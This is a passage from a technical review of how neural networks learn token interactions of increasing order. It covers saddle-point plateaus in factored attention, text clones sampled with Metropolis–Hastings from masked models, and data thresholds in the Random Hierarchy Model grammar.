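M records whether the remaining error correlates with the product of two visible tokens. Written out, it consists of three-token averages Γ(i,j,k) = E[x_i x_j x_k]:

M(m,l) = Γ(0,m,l) − Σ_j a_j Γ(j,m,l)

If the matrix a_k M has a positive eigenvalue for some k, a small change to the weights in the corresponding direction grows exponentially. The zero solution is then a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some directions.

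For Gaussian data with mean zero, every average of three tokens is zero, so M is zero and the first layer has nothing to amplify. Rende and colleagues proved that, for any given second layer, no choice of first-layer weights then gives a lower expected loss than B = 0. With even a slight penalty on large weights, B = 0 is the only stable outcome. In their simulations, the first layer's weights vanished during training on data with only pair interactions.

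For other data, they examined changes only on the diagonal of B, and their linearised equation omits the factor 2. In their example, Γ equals γ when all three indices coincide and is zero otherwise. Under the full equation, B(k,l) then grows at the rate −2γ a_k a_l. On the diagonal, this rate is −2γ a_k², which is positive only if γ is negative. Off the diagonal, the rate can also be positive when γ is positive, provided that a_k and a_l have opposite signs. Three-token correlations can therefore make the zero solution unstable, but don't always do so.

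### How the initial weights set the length of the plateau

Exponential growth from a small start produces a plateau. If a weight ε obeys dε/dt = gε, then ε(t) = ε(0)·e^(gt), and it reaches a given size θ after a time

t = (1/g) ln(θ/ε(0))

The plateau therefore lengthens with the logarithm of one over the initial weight.

In a made-up example, let x1 and x2 be independent fair coin flips with values +1 and −1, and let x0 = ½x1 + ½x1x2. The second layer learns a_1 = ½ and a_2 = 0, which lowers the loss from 0.25 to 0.125. The remaining error is ½x1x2, so M(1,2) = M(2,1) = ½ and the diagonal entries are zero. If B(1,1) and B(1,2) both start at ε, they grow at the rate g = 2 × ½ × ½ = ½. When they reach 0.1, the loss is still about 0.120, only 4 per cent below the plateau of 0.125, but it falls quickly after that.

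If we remove the part that x1 explains on its own, leaving x0 = x1x2 as in a noiseless version of the product reviews, no two tokens are correlated. No pair correlation then drives the second layer's growth, so a_1 stays near zero. The first layer's gradient contains a_1, so it is also tiny. To leading order, first-layer weights of size ε sustain a second-layer weight of only 2ε² and grow at the rate dε/dt = 4ε³. The wait is therefore about 1/(8ε(0)²), which depends on a power of the initial weight instead of its logarithm.

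The table gives the time the first-layer weights take to reach 0.1 in both cases. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so at a learning rate of 0.01, a time of 9.2 is 920 steps. In the first case, the count starts once the second layer has settled.

| Initial weight | x0 = ½x1 + ½x1x2 | x0 = x1x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1,240 |
| 0.001 | 9.2 | 125,000 |
| 0.0001 | 13.8 | 12.5 million |

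Pair correlations help the network learn the three-token term because they build up the second-layer weights that the first layer's gradient depends on. If the tokens interacted only jointly, the same network could stay on its first plateau for so long that it would seem unable to learn.

Other theories of small initial weights give the same two kinds of delay. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) derives how long a deep network takes to leave its first plateau when some of its layers start with weights of size ε. The time grows as ln(1/ε) with two such layers and as a power of 1/ε with three or more. The total number of layers affects only the constants. The proof requires an activation function with a positive slope at zero, which rules out squaring, but counting small factors gives a similar answer here. The term a_k λ_k² contains three small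 factors before a_k has grown and two afterward.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, analysed two-layer networks that are quadratic in their first-layer weights. The simplest such growth law is dv/dt = v², for which the wait before rapid growth is about 1/v(0). In the coin-flip example, the power is higher because the skip connection pulls a_1 back towards zero. In their simulations of linear attention, which omits the softmax, larger initial weights gave shorter plateaus, as the theory predicts. But Zhang and colleagues define a simple solution as one that needs few units, such as neurons or attention heads. A network can add units one at a time without raising the interaction order at each step, so their result doesn't imply that networks learn pairs before triples.

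### What the two-layer equations leave open

The equations describe a much simpler setup than the experiment, with two layers instead of three, one-dimensional tokens instead of a vocabulary of ten, and a squared loss instead of cross-entropy. They explain why the last layer changes first. Rende and colleagues state that the equations don't predict how long each plateau in the experiment lasts or how many sequences learning each interaction order requires.

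Researchers have derived such quantities in other simplified models. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) studies a small transformer that must find one relevant token in a sequence. The transformer's feedforward weights must align with the task before attention can learn, much as the second layer here must grow before the first does. Linearising the equations around the starting point gives an estimate of the plateau's length, which increases with the sequence length and the input dimension.

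Rende and colleagues calculated how the test loss of a single factored layer depends on the number of training sequences, using a squared loss and a Gaussian approximation of the data. The test loss at first rises as sequences are added, peaks when there are as many sequences as tokens in each sequence, and then falls, eventually as one over the square root of the number of sequences. A simulation with the original tokens and a logistic loss also showed a peak, though at a different training-set size. The calculation doesn't extend to deeper networks, so it can't show whether four-token interactions need more data than pairs.

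The order of the other two layers in the experiment is harder to explain. If each squared layer has its own skip connection, as in the two-layer design, the first and second layers contribute in the same way while their weights are small. Each adds a squared sum of tokens that the last layer receives directly. Either could then learn the three-token interactions, and the linearised equations give neither an advantage. Once one has learned them, the growth of the other depends on whether the remaining error correlates with products of three visible tokens, which would account for a second plateau. The second layer must have moved before the first for some other reason, perhaps the initial weights or the terms that the linearisation drops.

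The plateaus may also depend on the optimiser. Rende and colleagues used SGD for this experiment, and gradient flow is an idealised form of SGD. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient flow with a simplified form of Muon, an optimiser that gives all directions in a weight matrix's update about the same size. In a one-layer linear attention model with small initial weights, gradient flow learns one attention head at a time, whereas the simplified Muon avoids the saddle points and doesn't learn the heads one by one. If the same is true of factored attention, a different optimiser could shorten or remove the plateaus on the same four-token data.

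## Natural text with higher-order interactions removed

The energy function of natural text is unknown, so to run a similar test on it, Rende and colleagues made clones of a text dataset, each keeping interactions only up to a chosen order. They trained an ordinary transformer on the original text and measured its loss on every clone during training. If the transformer learns interactions among few tokens first, its loss should stop improving earlier on the clones that contain only those interactions.

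Text has no simple equivalent of the Gaussian clones that Refinetti and colleagues made of photographs, so Rende and colleagues generated text clones with factored networks, whose depth limits the order of the interactions they can capture.

### From a factored network to a clone

The first step is to train a factored network on the text by masked language modelling. Networks with two, four and six layers give clones with interactions among at most 3, 9 and 33 tokens. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the table V that describes how well tokens go together would have 100 million entries in every layer. Rende and colleagues limited it to rank 400, making it the product of a 10,000-by-400 matrix and a 400-by-10,000 matrix, which together have 8 million entries. They also added layer normalisation, which rescales the activations at each position to a standard size.

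The trained network predicts one hidden token at a time, but generating text requires a way to compare whole sequences. Rende and colleagues took the method from Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis-Hastings*. One hides each position in turn, reads off the logit of the token that actually stands there, and adds up the results:

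S(x) = Σ_i h_i(x_i)

A sequence then has probability exp(S(x))/Z. Z is a sum over all possible sequences and far too large to compute, but the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm doesn't need it. The algorithm hides one token of the current sequence and draws a replacement from the network's prediction for that position. It accepts the replacement with probability

min(1, exp[S(new) − S(old)] × p(old token)/p(new token))

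and otherwise keeps the old token. The last factor compensates for the network's habit of proposing likely tokens more often. Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.3 and the current word "cat" 0.1, and the sequence with "dog" scores 0.5 higher. The acceptance probability is then e^0.5 × 0.1/0.3 ≈ 0.55.

A sweep visits every position once. Rende and colleagues stopped after 20 sweeps and compared the result with runs of 70 sweeps. Long runs take a lot of computation because each proposal requires rescoring the whole sequence, with one prediction per position. For a sequence of 100 tokens, 20 sweeps take 2,000 proposals and about 200,000 predictions, and 70 sweeps take about 700,000 predictions.

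Text resampled word by word tends to be fluent locally but odd as a whole. In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) repeatedly masked and redrew words with BERT, a masked language model. Human raters found some of the resulting sentences unnatural, including "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters." Each neighbouring pair of words is ordinary, and the sentence is odd only when one reads both numbers together. A clone limited to interactions among three tokens should make more errors of this kind, since BERT has no such limit.

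### What the score keeps and what it changes

In a two-layer factored network without normalisation, each logit is a sum of terms that each involve at most three tokens, so the sum of all the logits, and therefore the energy function, has order at most three.

Goyal and colleagues also tested a score that adds up log-probabilities instead of logits. That score would not work for a clone, because even a one-layer network would then produce interactions of every order. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus log Σ_c exp h_i(c), and the subtracted term depends jointly on all the visible tokens. Layer normalisation causes a milder version of the same problem, because it divides by a quantity that depends on all the tokens that contribute to a position. The limits of 3, 9 and 33 are therefore exact only without layer normalisation.

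Adding up logits also changes the strength of the interactions. For one factored layer with symmetric tables, the logit at position i contains every pair that includes i, so the sum counts each pair twice. The sampler therefore draws from a distribution whose pair interactions are twice as strong as the ones the network learned. Halving the score would correct this, but a three-token term is counted three times, so no single factor corrects both pairs and triples. The maximum order stays the same, although the relative strengths of the interactions may change.

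A simpler sampler would accept every replacement, as the Gibbs sampling of the four-token data did. But unlike the exact probabilities used there, a masked model's predictions might not be consistent with any joint distribution. Goyal and colleagues give an example with two tokens where no joint distribution fits both of the model's predictions. The model copies the second token with 99 per cent probability when predicting the first, but picks at random, regardless of the first token, when predicting the second.

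Real models have this fault to a lesser degree. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) demonstrates it in BERT-style models with bigrams from ordinary text. Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) measured its size in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*. They changed two words of a passage one after the other, in each order, and multiplied the model's probability ratios for the two changes. The order shouldn't affect the product, because both orders compare the same two passages. In five BERT-type models, the logarithms of the two products differed by 0.64 to 0.80 on average over 300 trials per model, a factor of about two. The difference is zero for GPT-2, which predicts from left to right and so defines a joint distribution.

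Metropolis–Hastings avoids the inconsistency by sampling from the distribution defined by a fixed score, but that distribution was not fitted to the text. Yamakoshi and colleagues compared a Metropolis–Hastings sampler of this type with one that accepts every replacement, both using BERT. The rank correlation between word frequencies in the samples and in the training corpus was 0.48 with Metropolis–Hastings and 0.75 without the acceptance step. Metropolis–Hastings produced too many proper names, such as Nina and Jones. If the same happens with factored networks, a clone can misrepresent even the single-token frequencies it should preserve.

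Comparing a clone's statistics with those of real text would reveal such errors. *Phylogenetic Corrections and Higher-Order Sequence Statistics in Protein Families* (2025) applies this check to proteins. It compares sequences from a pairwise model and from a transformer with real sequences that neither model has seen, using sets of equal size so that sampling noise affects them all equally.

### Loss on the clones during training

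Rende and colleagues tested a four-layer BERT-style transformer with ordinary attention, trained on TinyStories. Besides the three clones from factored networks, they sampled a fourth from a BERT-style model with no set limit on interaction order. The tested model's losses on all four clones coincided until about step 6,000, then diverged.

| Source of the clone | Interaction order, at most | Loss nearly flat after |
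|---|---|---|
| Two factored layers | 3 | 10,000 steps |
| Four factored layers | 9 | 30,000 steps |
| Six factored layers | 33 | still falling at 100,000 |
| BERT-style model | no set limit | still falling at 100,000 |

The early losses agree, so up to step 6,000 the model apparently used only statistics that all four clones share. The agreement is also some evidence that Metropolis–Hastings did not badly distort the common words in just one clone, since that would probably have made the early losses differ. This comparison cannot detect a distortion shared by all four.

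Between steps 10,000 and 30,000, the model improved on the clone with interactions of up to nine tokens but hardly improved on the order-3 clone, which has interactions of at most three. This is the central evidence that transformers learn many-token interactions later in natural text. The n-gram tests on Pythia could not isolate this kind of dependency. The clones differ in how many tokens interact, with no deliberate limit on the distance between them. Factored attention connects all positions, so even the order-3 clone can contain dependencies between distant tokens.

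Rende and colleagues found the same order of learning with WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles totaling about 100 million words. TinyStories has a small vocabulary and simple plots, so a result found only there could reflect how its stories are written. They also tested a two-layer GPT-Neo, an open next-token prediction model designed by EleutherAI. Its loss on the low-order clones stopped improving within 500 steps.

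The difference between 500 and 10,000 steps is little evidence of which task is easier. Next-token prediction trains on every position of a sequence, while masked language modelling trains only on the hidden ones, and batch size and learning rate also affect the number of steps. The useful comparison is between clones within a single run.

The order of a clone is also harder to interpret for next-token prediction, because the model has no access to later tokens. Averaging over those tokens can create interactions among the remaining ones. Suppose four spins don't interact with each other, but each interacts with a fifth at strength 1. If the fifth comes later, averaging over it gives the distribution of the other four a four-spin term of strength −0.25. A clone whose energy has only pair terms can therefore still require a left-to-right model to combine several earlier tokens.

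### What a flat curve means

As with the artificial text for Pythia, the loss on a clone includes a penalty for predictions that differ from the clone's own probabilities. A flat curve shows only that the total penalty has stopped changing. The penalty may still be above zero, so the model may not have finished learning the interactions in that clone.

A model that had learned the low-order interactions perfectly and then moved on to higher-order ones should get worse on the clone. An example is a version of the earlier reviews, each with two words and a smiling or frowning face, in which the first word carries some information by itself. All four combinations of words are equally common, and the face agrees with the first word 90 per cent of the time if the second word is "good" and 60 per cent if it is "bad". In the pairwise clone, the face agrees with the first word 75 per cent of the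 time whatever the second word is.

| Predictor of the face | Loss on real data | Loss on pairwise clone |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the first word only | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| Uses both words jointly | 0.499 | 0.633 |

Once the model learns the joint rule, its loss falls by 0.063 nats on the real data and rises by 0.071 on the clone. The loss rises on the clone because the model's predictions now depend on the second word, which doesn't matter there.

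The Pythia models showed such a rise on bigram text, but Rende and colleagues' curves level off, so something must limit or offset the damage. Many higher-order patterns in text probably matter only after particular combinations of words. If a clone rarely contains those combinations, learning the patterns does little to worsen the model's predictions on it. The model may also keep improving on some low-order interactions, such as those of rare words, while its predictions get worse elsewhere. In that case, the model would still be learning low-order interactions at step 10,000, and the curve would be flat because a slow improvement and a similar decline cancel out.

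The low-order curves do reach what the abstract calls "a saturation point in the prediction error". But this error is measured on the clones, so saturation doesn't necessarily mean that the model has nothing left to learn about pairs or triples in real text.

A different experiment could decide between these readings. Following Refinetti and colleagues' method for images, one could train two identical transformers, one on the order-3 clone and the other on TinyStories, and test both on TinyStories. As long as the two did equally well, nothing beyond the clone's statistics could account for the performance of the model trained on TinyStories. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that controlled changes to the training data would give the strongest evidence about the effect of data statistics, but are usually too expensive at realistic scales.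 Cost should be less of an obstacle for a four-layer model trained on TinyStories.

### Could poor clones produce the same ordering?

Suppose someone made three test sets by randomly replacing 50, 20 and 5 per cent of the words in TinyStories. The loss on the most damaged set would probably level off first, because its context is too corrupted for subtle patterns to help. The curves would level off in the same sequence as Rende and colleagues' curves, even without any controlled difference in interaction order. The clones therefore have to differ mainly in interaction order, not just in how closely they resemble real text.

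This could go wrong if the sampling is incomplete. In BERT-type models, a sampler can reach sequences that it rarely leaves. Sana and colleagues ran 30 chains of 10,000 single-token updates on BERT, without an acceptance step, and found 17 such traps, which lasted 671 updates on average. For a sequence of 20 tokens, that is about 34 sweeps, more than the 20 sweeps Rende and colleagues used. The longest trap, a string of full stops, lasted 4,950 updates. Yamakoshi and colleagues discarded the first 1,000 sweeps of each chain as a precaution. Before they added occasional restarts, some of their chains repeated one sentence for 5,000 sweeps.

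Stopping the chains too soon could create the ordering that Rende and colleagues observed if the chains start from real stories. The clones would then keep some of the higher-order structure that they should lack. Deeper networks make more confident predictions, so their chains probably move more slowly and keep more of it. This leftover structure would make the deeper clones resemble real text more closely and separate the curves in the observed order. If the chains start from random tokens or from the network's own guesses, as in Goyal and colleagues' algorithm, stopping early leaves the text with too little structure. This would affect the deeper clones most and tend to weaken the ordering.

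The check against 70 sweeps helps with both cases, since a clone that is still drifting at 20 sweeps should look different at 70, but it can't detect a trap that lasts through both runs. Traps are probably less of a concern for the two-layer factored network than for BERT, whose training and architecture allow much sharper predictions, so this objection applies least to the order-3 curve.

The rank limit is a separate problem because training a rank-400 table on text favours the interactions that reduce the loss most, which tend to involve common words. The order-3 clone may therefore lack many pair interactions of rare words. Kunstner and Bach found that, for bigram tables, gradient descent can be very late to learn pairs that begin with rare tokens. A model could still be learning such pairs from TinyStories after step 10,000, and the curve for the clone would stay flat because the clone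 doesn't contain them. The flat curve would then mean only that the model learns common low-order interactions first.

Adding depth increases the total size of the token tables as well as the interaction order. At rank 400, the tables have 16 million entries in the two-layer network, 32 million in the four-layer network and 48 million in the six-layer network. A factored layer uses the same token table for all pairs of positions, so it fits text poorly, because neighbouring words relate to each other differently from distant ones. More layers provide more tables, so a deeper network may also represent pairs and triples better. Some of the difference between the order-3 and order-9 clones could therefore come from better low-order interactions in the order-9 clone.

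Several controls that need little compute would separate these effects. One could make clones at the same depth with ranks of 100, 400 and 1,000 and see how far the saturation point moves. If rank shifted it as much as depth does, the interpretation in terms of interaction order would be in doubt. One could also compare networks of different depths with the same total number of weights. Real text with random replacements would show how much of the ordering comes from general damage to the text.

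Even a perfect sampler would leave the true interaction order of the text unknown. Six layers allow products of up to 32 visible tokens, but training may give most of these products negligible weight. Rende and colleagues therefore describe the clones as capturing interactions "up to a specified order". The continued improvement on the order-33 clone shows that the six-layer network captured something useful that the four-layer network missed. This may be an interaction among ten tokens or a better account of interactions among five, so it isn't evidence that TinyStories contains interactions among 33 tokens. The clones also leave large gaps between orders, so they can't show on their own that the model learns three-token interactions before four-token ones. The experiment with artificial four-token data is still the best evidence for that sequence.

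### Clones of images

The most similar later experiments use images, which are much easier to clone. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, on greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10. They tested it on Gaussian clones that matched either the mean of the photographs or both the mean and the covariance. For about the first 1,000 steps, the model removed noise equally well from real photographs and from the clone with the same mean and covariance. After that, it did better on the photographs but stopped improving on the clones. A second dataset, of celebrity faces, showed the same sequence.

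These clones don't require a trained generator or a Markov chain, so the objections about rank and incomplete sampling don't apply. The result shows that the pattern of curves can arise with accurate clones. However, it covers only one transition, from pairwise statistics to everything else, and doesn't confirm the particular step counts in the text experiments.

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tests the reverse intervention on classifiers, removing low-order information from the training data, for instance by giving all classes the same mean. It finds that this makes learning harder, apparently even for very wide networks. Removing differences in covariance as well can backfire, because the procedure may add class information to the higher-order statistics, which a network then learns to exploit after many epochs. Removing interactions of one order can thus create interactions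 of another, which is also a hazard when editing text this way.

Bardone and colleagues then derived how many examples each kind of statistic requires. Their artificial inputs have d dimensions and look like Gaussian noise in all directions except two. Along one, the variance is larger, which shows up in pairwise statistics. Along the other, the variance is normal but the distribution isn't Gaussian, which shows up only in fourth-order statistics. A simple denoiser starts with a random weight vector, whose overlap α with either direction is about 1/√d, and has to turn it towards these directions.

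Near the start, the overlap with the first direction grows in proportion to α, and the overlap with the second in proportion to α³. The same cubic law held back the first layer in the coin-flip example with no pair correlations. Learning the pairwise direction takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d, and learning the fourth-order direction takes at least about d³. With 100 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 examples for the pairwise direction and at least a million for the fourth-order direction. The proof keeps the weight vector at a fixed length. Without this constraint, gradient descent can stay close to its starting solution.

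If the hidden variables behind the two directions are correlated, the number of examples needed to learn the fourth-order direction also becomes proportional to d. The pairwise signal then helps the denoiser find the fourth-order direction, much as pair correlations helped the factored network learn a three-token term. Each step in this model uses a fresh example, so learning higher-order structure takes both more steps and more data.

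## A random grammar learned from increasing amounts of data

Cagnetta and Wyart studied how much data each stage of learning requires, separately from how many training steps it takes. They trained separate networks on training sets of different sizes, using an artificial grammar simple enough that they could calculate in advance how many sequences each drop in the loss should require.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

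Their grammars come from the Random Hierarchy Model, which Cagnetta, Wyart and three colleagues introduced for classification tasks in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023). Every level of the tree has its own vocabulary of v symbols. Each hidden symbol has m equally likely rules, and each rule replaces the symbol with s symbols from the level below. Generation starts from a random root symbol and produces a sequence of s^L tokens after L rounds of replacement.

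The rules themselves are random. For each level, the experimenter draws v·m of the v^s possible strings of s symbols and assigns m of them to each parent. No string has two parents, so the children always identify their parent. The fraction of strings that the grammar uses is

f = v·m/v^s = m/v^(s−1)

If f = 1, every sequence of tokens is equally likely, and the earlier tokens carry no information about the last one. If m = 1, each root produces only one sequence.

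A small made-up grammar with v = 3, s = 2, m = 2 and L = 3 could have these rules:

```
Root      R → X Y or Z Z     S → Y X or X Z     T → Z X or Y Y
Level 2   X → A B or C C     Y → B A or A C     Z → C A or B B
Level 1   A → a b or c c     B → b a or a c     C → b b or c a
```

Suppose the random draw gives the root S and then its rule Y X. Y becomes A C and X becomes A B, and each of the four level-1 symbols becomes two tokens:

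```
Root      S
Level 2   Y           X
Level 1   A     C     A     B
Tokens    c c   b b   a b   a c
```

The network receives the first seven tokens and has to predict the eighth. Someone who knows the rules can do this by starting with the seventh token and working backward. The seventh token is a, and only "a b" and "a c" begin with a, so the last token is b or c. The fifth and sixth tokens, "a b", come from A. At level 2, A comes first only in A B and A C, so the last token's parent is B or C. Neither B nor C produces "a b", but B produces "a c", so the last token is c.

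In Cagnetta and Wyart's main experiment with transformers, v = 32, s = 2, m = 8 and L = 3. The grammar uses 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs at each level, so f = ¼. Choosing one of 32 roots and then one of 8 rules seven times gives 32 × 8⁷ ≈ 67 million possible sequences of eight tokens.

### Why the correlations fall in steps

The last token correlates most strongly with its sibling. Each grammatical pair of sibling tokens occurs with a probability of about 1/(v·m) = 1/256, and the other pairs never occur. If the two tokens were independent, every pair would occur with a probability of about 1/v² = 1/1,024. Subtracting this from the actual probability gives a correlation of about 0.0029 for the grammatical quarter of the pairs and −0.00098 for the rest. The root mean square over all pairs is 0.0017.

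Correlations with more distant tokens are weaker because a single token says little about its parent. A given token in a given position appears in about m rules, which mostly belong to different parents. Its correlation with a token elsewhere in the tree is roughly an average over those m parents. Since the rules are random, the parents' correlations have random signs, and averaging m of them reduces the typical size by a factor of √m. The same happens on the branch that leads down to the last token. Each additional level therefore divides the typical correlation by √m × √m = m, which gives

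C_ℓ = √[(1 − f)/(v³·m^(2ℓ−1))]

Here ℓ is the level of the lowest hidden symbol above both tokens. The exponent 2ℓ − 1 is the number of rules on the path between them, which is one for siblings (ℓ = 1), three for ℓ = 2, and five for ℓ = 3.

The typical correlation between a token and the last token depends only on their lowest common ancestor. For s = 2, it is constant over distances 2 and 3, drops by a factor of m, and is constant again from 4 to 7. Across these steps, the correlation falls roughly as a power of the distance, t^(−β), with β = log m/log s. For m = 8 and s = 2, β is 3.

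Cagnetta and Wyart derived the formula for large v and m by averaging over random grammars, and it agreed with correlations measured in generated data. At m = 8 it is still an approximation. For example, the derivation treats token frequencies as equal, but in a single grammar they differ from 1/v by about 30 per cent. A model that learned only these frequencies would still lower its loss by only about 0.05 nats from ln 32 = 3.47. Training on these data therefore has almost no equivalent of the single-token stage in the Pythia models.

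### From sampling noise to an effective context window

A learner has to estimate the correlations from P training sequences. Each combination of two tokens has a probability of about 1/v², so its measured frequency has a typical error of

(v²·P)^(−1/2)

The errors in the separate token frequencies contribute much less. With 1,000 sequences and v = 32, the error is about 0.001. The sibling correlation of 0.0017 is larger than that, but the next one, 0.00021, is far smaller. The two are equal when C_ℓ² = 1/(v²·P), which gives the threshold for each level:

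P_ℓ = v·m^(2ℓ−1)/(1 − f)

(The paper's equation 12 also prints an intermediate expression, 1/(v²·C_ℓ), where the result requires C_ℓ².)

Apart from the factor 1/(1 − f), the threshold equals the number of ways to make the choices that determine two tokens. There are v options for their common ancestor, m for its rule, and m² for each further level, because a rule is chosen on each of the two branches.

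For the grammar with 32 tokens, the thresholds are about 341, 21,800 and 1.4 million sequences. A training set of 10,000 sequences is therefore only large enough to detect the correlation with the sibling. Cagnetta and Wyart say such a training set has an effective context window of one token, even if the network receives all seven. The window grows to three tokens above the second threshold and seven above the third. Its size grows roughly as P^(1/(2β)), so doubling it in this grammar takes m² = 64 times as many sequences.

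The thresholds apply to the individual entries of the correlation table. A statistical test that pooled all 1,024 entries could detect dependence between two positions from perhaps a twentieth as many sequences. But prediction depends on the individual entries, because they show which tokens go together.

### How far the loss can fall at each level

Let N_ℓ be the average number of tokens that could still come last, given the s^ℓ − 1 tokens before it. With no context, N_0 = v. With context, the true token is always possible. Each of the other v − 1 tokens is possible only if it completes one of the strings that the remaining candidates for its parent can produce. There are N_(ℓ−1) such candidates on average, with m strings each, so

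N_ℓ = 1 + (v − 1)(m·N_(ℓ−1) − 1)/(v^s − 1)

For the main experiment, this gives an average of 8.73, 3.09 and 1.72 possible tokens at levels 1, 2 and 3. These tokens are about equally likely, so the loss is the average of the logarithm of their number, which is at most the logarithm of the average number. The loss is therefore at most 2.17, 1.13 and 0.54 nats at the three levels.

A learner could approach these losses without discovering any hidden symbols, by counting every string of s^ℓ tokens, as an n-gram model does. It would have to see each string at least once, and for s = 2 there are v·m^(2^ℓ−1) strings, because every hidden symbol in the subtree multiplies the number by m.

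| Level | Preceding tokens used | Typical correlation | Threshold P_ℓ | Strings to count | Loss, at most (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0017 | 341 | 256 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.00021 | 21,800 | 16,400 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.000026 | 1.4 million | 67 million | 0.54 |

Counting needs about as much data as the correlations do at the first two levels, but 48 times as much at the third, where even 67 million random sequences would leave out more than a third of the possible ones. So in this experiment, only the third step in the loss can distinguish a network that counts from one that uses the tree.

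### Recovering the hidden symbols

To predict the last token at level 3, a learner that already knew the hidden symbols would need only the seventh token, the level-1 symbol above tokens five and six, and the level-2 symbol above the first four. Together with the last token, these form about v·m³ = 16,400 combinations. The learner therefore needs most of the 1.4 million sequences to find the hidden symbols.

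In the small grammar with the tokens a, b and c, we can find them from a table of what follows each pair. The rows below are the pairs that can occupy positions 5 and 6, and the columns give the probability of each last token given only that pair.

| Pair in positions 5 and 6 | Last token a | Last token b | Last token c | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | A |
| c c | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | A |
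| b a | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | B |
| a c | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | B |
| b b | ¼ | ½ | ¼ | C |
| c a | ¼ | ½ | ¼ | C |

The six pairs form three groups, and the pairs in each group have identical rows and the same parent. Their rows match because, in a context-free grammar, the rest of the sequence doesn't depend on whether A turns into "a b" or "c c". Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, call such pairs synonyms, because exchanging one for the other leaves the sentence grammatical. Even without the rules or the symbols' names, a learner can group the pairs by their rows and treat each group as a hidden symbol.

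Single tokens can't be grouped this way, because an a in position 5 can come from A or from B. The probabilities of the last token after it (⅜ for a, ¼ for b and ⅜ for c) are therefore a mixture of two rows.

The table therefore describes three tokens jointly (the pair and the last token), or s + 1 tokens in a general grammar. Cagnetta and Wyart derive their thresholds from correlations between two tokens, but inferring hidden symbols from correlations uses a higher-order statistic. In this grammar, a model that extends its range also has to combine more tokens, so the experiments don't separate range from interaction order.

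Adding a token to the statistic doesn't raise the threshold. A given pair occurs m times less often than a given token, so the estimated probabilities of what follows it have errors √m times as large. But the pair identifies its parent exactly, which makes the true differences between rows of probabilities √m times as large too. For v = 32 and m = 8, each combination of a grammatical pair and a last token occurs fewer than three times, on average, in 21,800 sequences. With that much data, the true differences are about as large as the errors, and a learner can decide which pairs belong together by comparing all 32 entries of their rows. In the model of Bardone and colleagues, by contrast, fourth-order statistics generally needed far more examples than pairwise ones.

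The learner can then repeat this procedure to find the next level. In a sequence of eight tokens, a learner with 1.4 million examples can group the pairs in positions 1–2 and 3–4 by their correlation with the last token. This gives it two level-1 symbols, which form a new pair that it can group in the same way. A level-1 symbol is one rule closer to the last token than its children are, so its correlation with that token is stronger, and data sufficient for the first grouping are also sufficient for the second.

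The data contain enough information to find the deeper levels from fewer sequences than these thresholds. Korchinski and colleagues analyse a learner that, once it has found the level-1 symbols, uses them to predict one another instead of a token, which makes each new level as easy to find as the first. For suitably well-behaved random grammars, they prove that a clustering algorithm of this kind recovers every hidden level below the root from about v·m³ sequences, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the depth. In a test with five levels, the number of sequences required grew as m to the power 3.1 ± 0.3. Cagnetta and Wyart's theory requires many more sequences at level 3 because their learner compares everything only with the last token.

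### How steps add up to a power law

Language models tend to improve smoothly as a power of the amount of training data, which is called a scaling law. The grammar produces a power law from a series of steps. Even an infinitely deep tree with v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2 would leave an average of 1.28 possible last tokens, giving a bound of 0.247 nats. The next table lists the thresholds and how far each bound is above that floor, including two levels that the experiment's tree doesn't have.

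| Level | Sequences needed | Excess over the floor (nats) | Ratio to the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.22 | – |
| 1 | 341 | 1.92 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 21,800 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1.4 million | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 89 million | 0.080 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 5.7 billion | 0.020 | 0.25 |

Each level multiplies the required data by m² = 64. The excess falls by a ratio that approaches f = ¼, because on average a wrong token survives a further level of context with that probability. If the excess is proportional to f^ℓ and P to m^(2ℓ), eliminating ℓ gives

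excess ∝ P^(−α), with α = log(1/f)/(2 log m)

For this grammar α is ⅓. (The paper gives the exponent as log f/(2 log m), which is negative, and then puts another minus sign in front of it. The magnitude is the same.)

The power law describes the overall trend across the steps, and only after the first few. While many tokens are still possible, the bound falls by similar amounts at each level, 1.30 nats and then 1.04, so the loss decreases roughly with the logarithm of P. A three-level tree barely gets past this early regime. In their 2025 experiments, Cagnetta and colleagues used four levels and subtracted the floor from their transformers' measured loss. The remaining excess loss declined with the predicted exponent for several values of v and m.

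On this account, sudden improvements at particular training-set sizes and a smooth scaling law can have the same cause. This may also be true of real language models, but it has not been established, because many other mechanisms produce power laws. For instance, a model that only memorises its examples can produce one when the data has Zipf-distributed frequencies, even without a hierarchy.

### The measured learning curves

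To test the thresholds, Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers with three attention layers of 16 heads each. They left out the usual feedforward layers, residual connections and normalisation because they had found that these made no difference on such data. The networks were large enough to reach a training loss of 0.001 nats, far below the loss that any predictor can reach on new sequences, so a lack of capacity can't explain the plateaus. Each curve is an average over eight random grammars and initialisations.

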